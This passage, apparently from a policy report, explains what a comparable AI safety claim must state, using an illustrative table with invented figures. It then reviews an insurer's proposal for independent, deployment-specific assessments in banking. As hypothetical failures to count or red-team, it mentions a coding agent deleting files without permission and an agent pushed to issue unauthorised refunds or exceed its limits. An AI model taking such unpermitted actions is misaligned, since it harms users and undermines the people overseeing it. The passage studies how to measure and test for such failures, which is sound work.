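### What a comparable claim has to state

Readers can compare a safety claim with others only if it includes what they would otherwise have to guess. The table gives such a claim for two of the example systems. All values are invented.

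| What to state | Triage assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Release 4.2, with its model and instructions | Release 7.0, with its model, tools and permissions |
| Conditions of use | Adults writing in English; a nurse reads each conversation | Internal projects with daily backups |
| Event counted | Emergency marked as non-urgent | File deleted without permission |
| Unit of exposure | One emergency | One task of up to 200 commands |
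| Severity | Possible death or lasting injury | Up to a day of lost work |
| Threshold | At most 2% | At most 0.2% |
| Result | 3 of 600 | 0 of 3,000 |
| Uncertainty (95% upper limit) | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The report would also have to identify who chose the cases and who judged them, since a developer that does both can make almost any system look good.

With this information, a hospital could compare the assistant with a rival whose test used the same event, unit and conditions. It could also see when a comparison would be unfair. If the rival's developer had tested only conversations that no nurse read, the rival's higher rate of missed emergencies might be little evidence that it is the worse product.

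Both systems meet their thresholds, and a reader could even convert their upper limits to failures per year. In a hospital that sees 2,000 emergencies a year, the assistant's upper limit corresponds to about 26 missed emergencies. In a firm that gives its agent 5,000 tasks a year, the agent's upper limit corresponds to 5 deleted files.

But those numbers don't make the coding agent five times as safe. Ranking the two requires deciding how many lost days of work are as bad as a missed emergency. A severity scale from 1 to 5 wouldn't avoid that decision, because the committee assigning the grades would be making it. Across sectors, the bank can compare only whether the hospital's claim is complete, whether independent people checked it, and whether the system met the limit that medicine set for it.

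### AIUC's deployment-specific conclusions

The AI insurer AIUC (the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company) has proposed something close to this for finance. In July 2026 it submitted *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board. For important or high-risk uses of AI, AIUC wants independent reviewers to write a conclusion about the particular deployment. The conclusion would identify the system and what the bank allows it to do, the evidence and tests, the main findings and limitations, the remaining risks, any conditions of approval, who is responsible for the decision, and which changes would require a new assessment.

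Like the FDA's discussion paper, AIUC wants assessors to examine the finished system, because a supplier's certificate or a test of the underlying model can't show how well the bank has configured and controlled it. In AIUC's example, an agent might issue an unauthorised refund. The assessor would try to make the agent use the wrong payment tool or exceed its limit, then report the criteria, findings, any repairs and retest results. The bank would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

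AIUC also lists changes that should lead to reassessment, including a new model version, new instructions, new tools, higher transaction limits and a different group of customers. The bank would normally repeat only the tests that the change affected, if it could show that the rest of the system had not changed.

AIUC discloses a commercial interest. It owns a private standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, runs technical tests for it and issues the certificates, so it could gain if regulators encouraged more outside assessment. It says its recommendations are neutral between suppliers, and it concedes that a bank's own independent staff could do the review and that relying on a few assurance companies could spread the same false confidence through the whole industry. The interest seems most relevant to its advice on when a bank should hire an outside assessor. Its long list of reasons to hire one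 includes substantial autonomy, critical operations and the bank's own appetite for risk. The interest matters less for the contents of the conclusion, which readers can judge on their merits.

The contents AIUC asks for are mostly good, but they would not make two conclusions comparable on their own. AIUC asks for test methods, acceptance criteria and results, but not specifically for a unit of exposure or a margin of error, and it doesn't want the Board to prescribe a standard package of evidence. One bank could report errors per memo and another errors per figure, and both would meet AIUC's request. A financial profile could fix this with fairly little work by adding the two missing items and a counting rule for each common use.

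AIUC also wants a common minimum taxonomy for incidents and near misses, covering the source of the failure, its consequences, how long it took to detect and which control limited the damage. It defines a near miss as an event that could reasonably have become an incident but didn't, for example because a control worked. This definition is sensible, but it can make a careful organisation look bad. If a bank's software blocks 500 unauthorised payments and logs each one, the bank has 500 near misses to report. A bank without such software may report none because the payments went through unnoticed.
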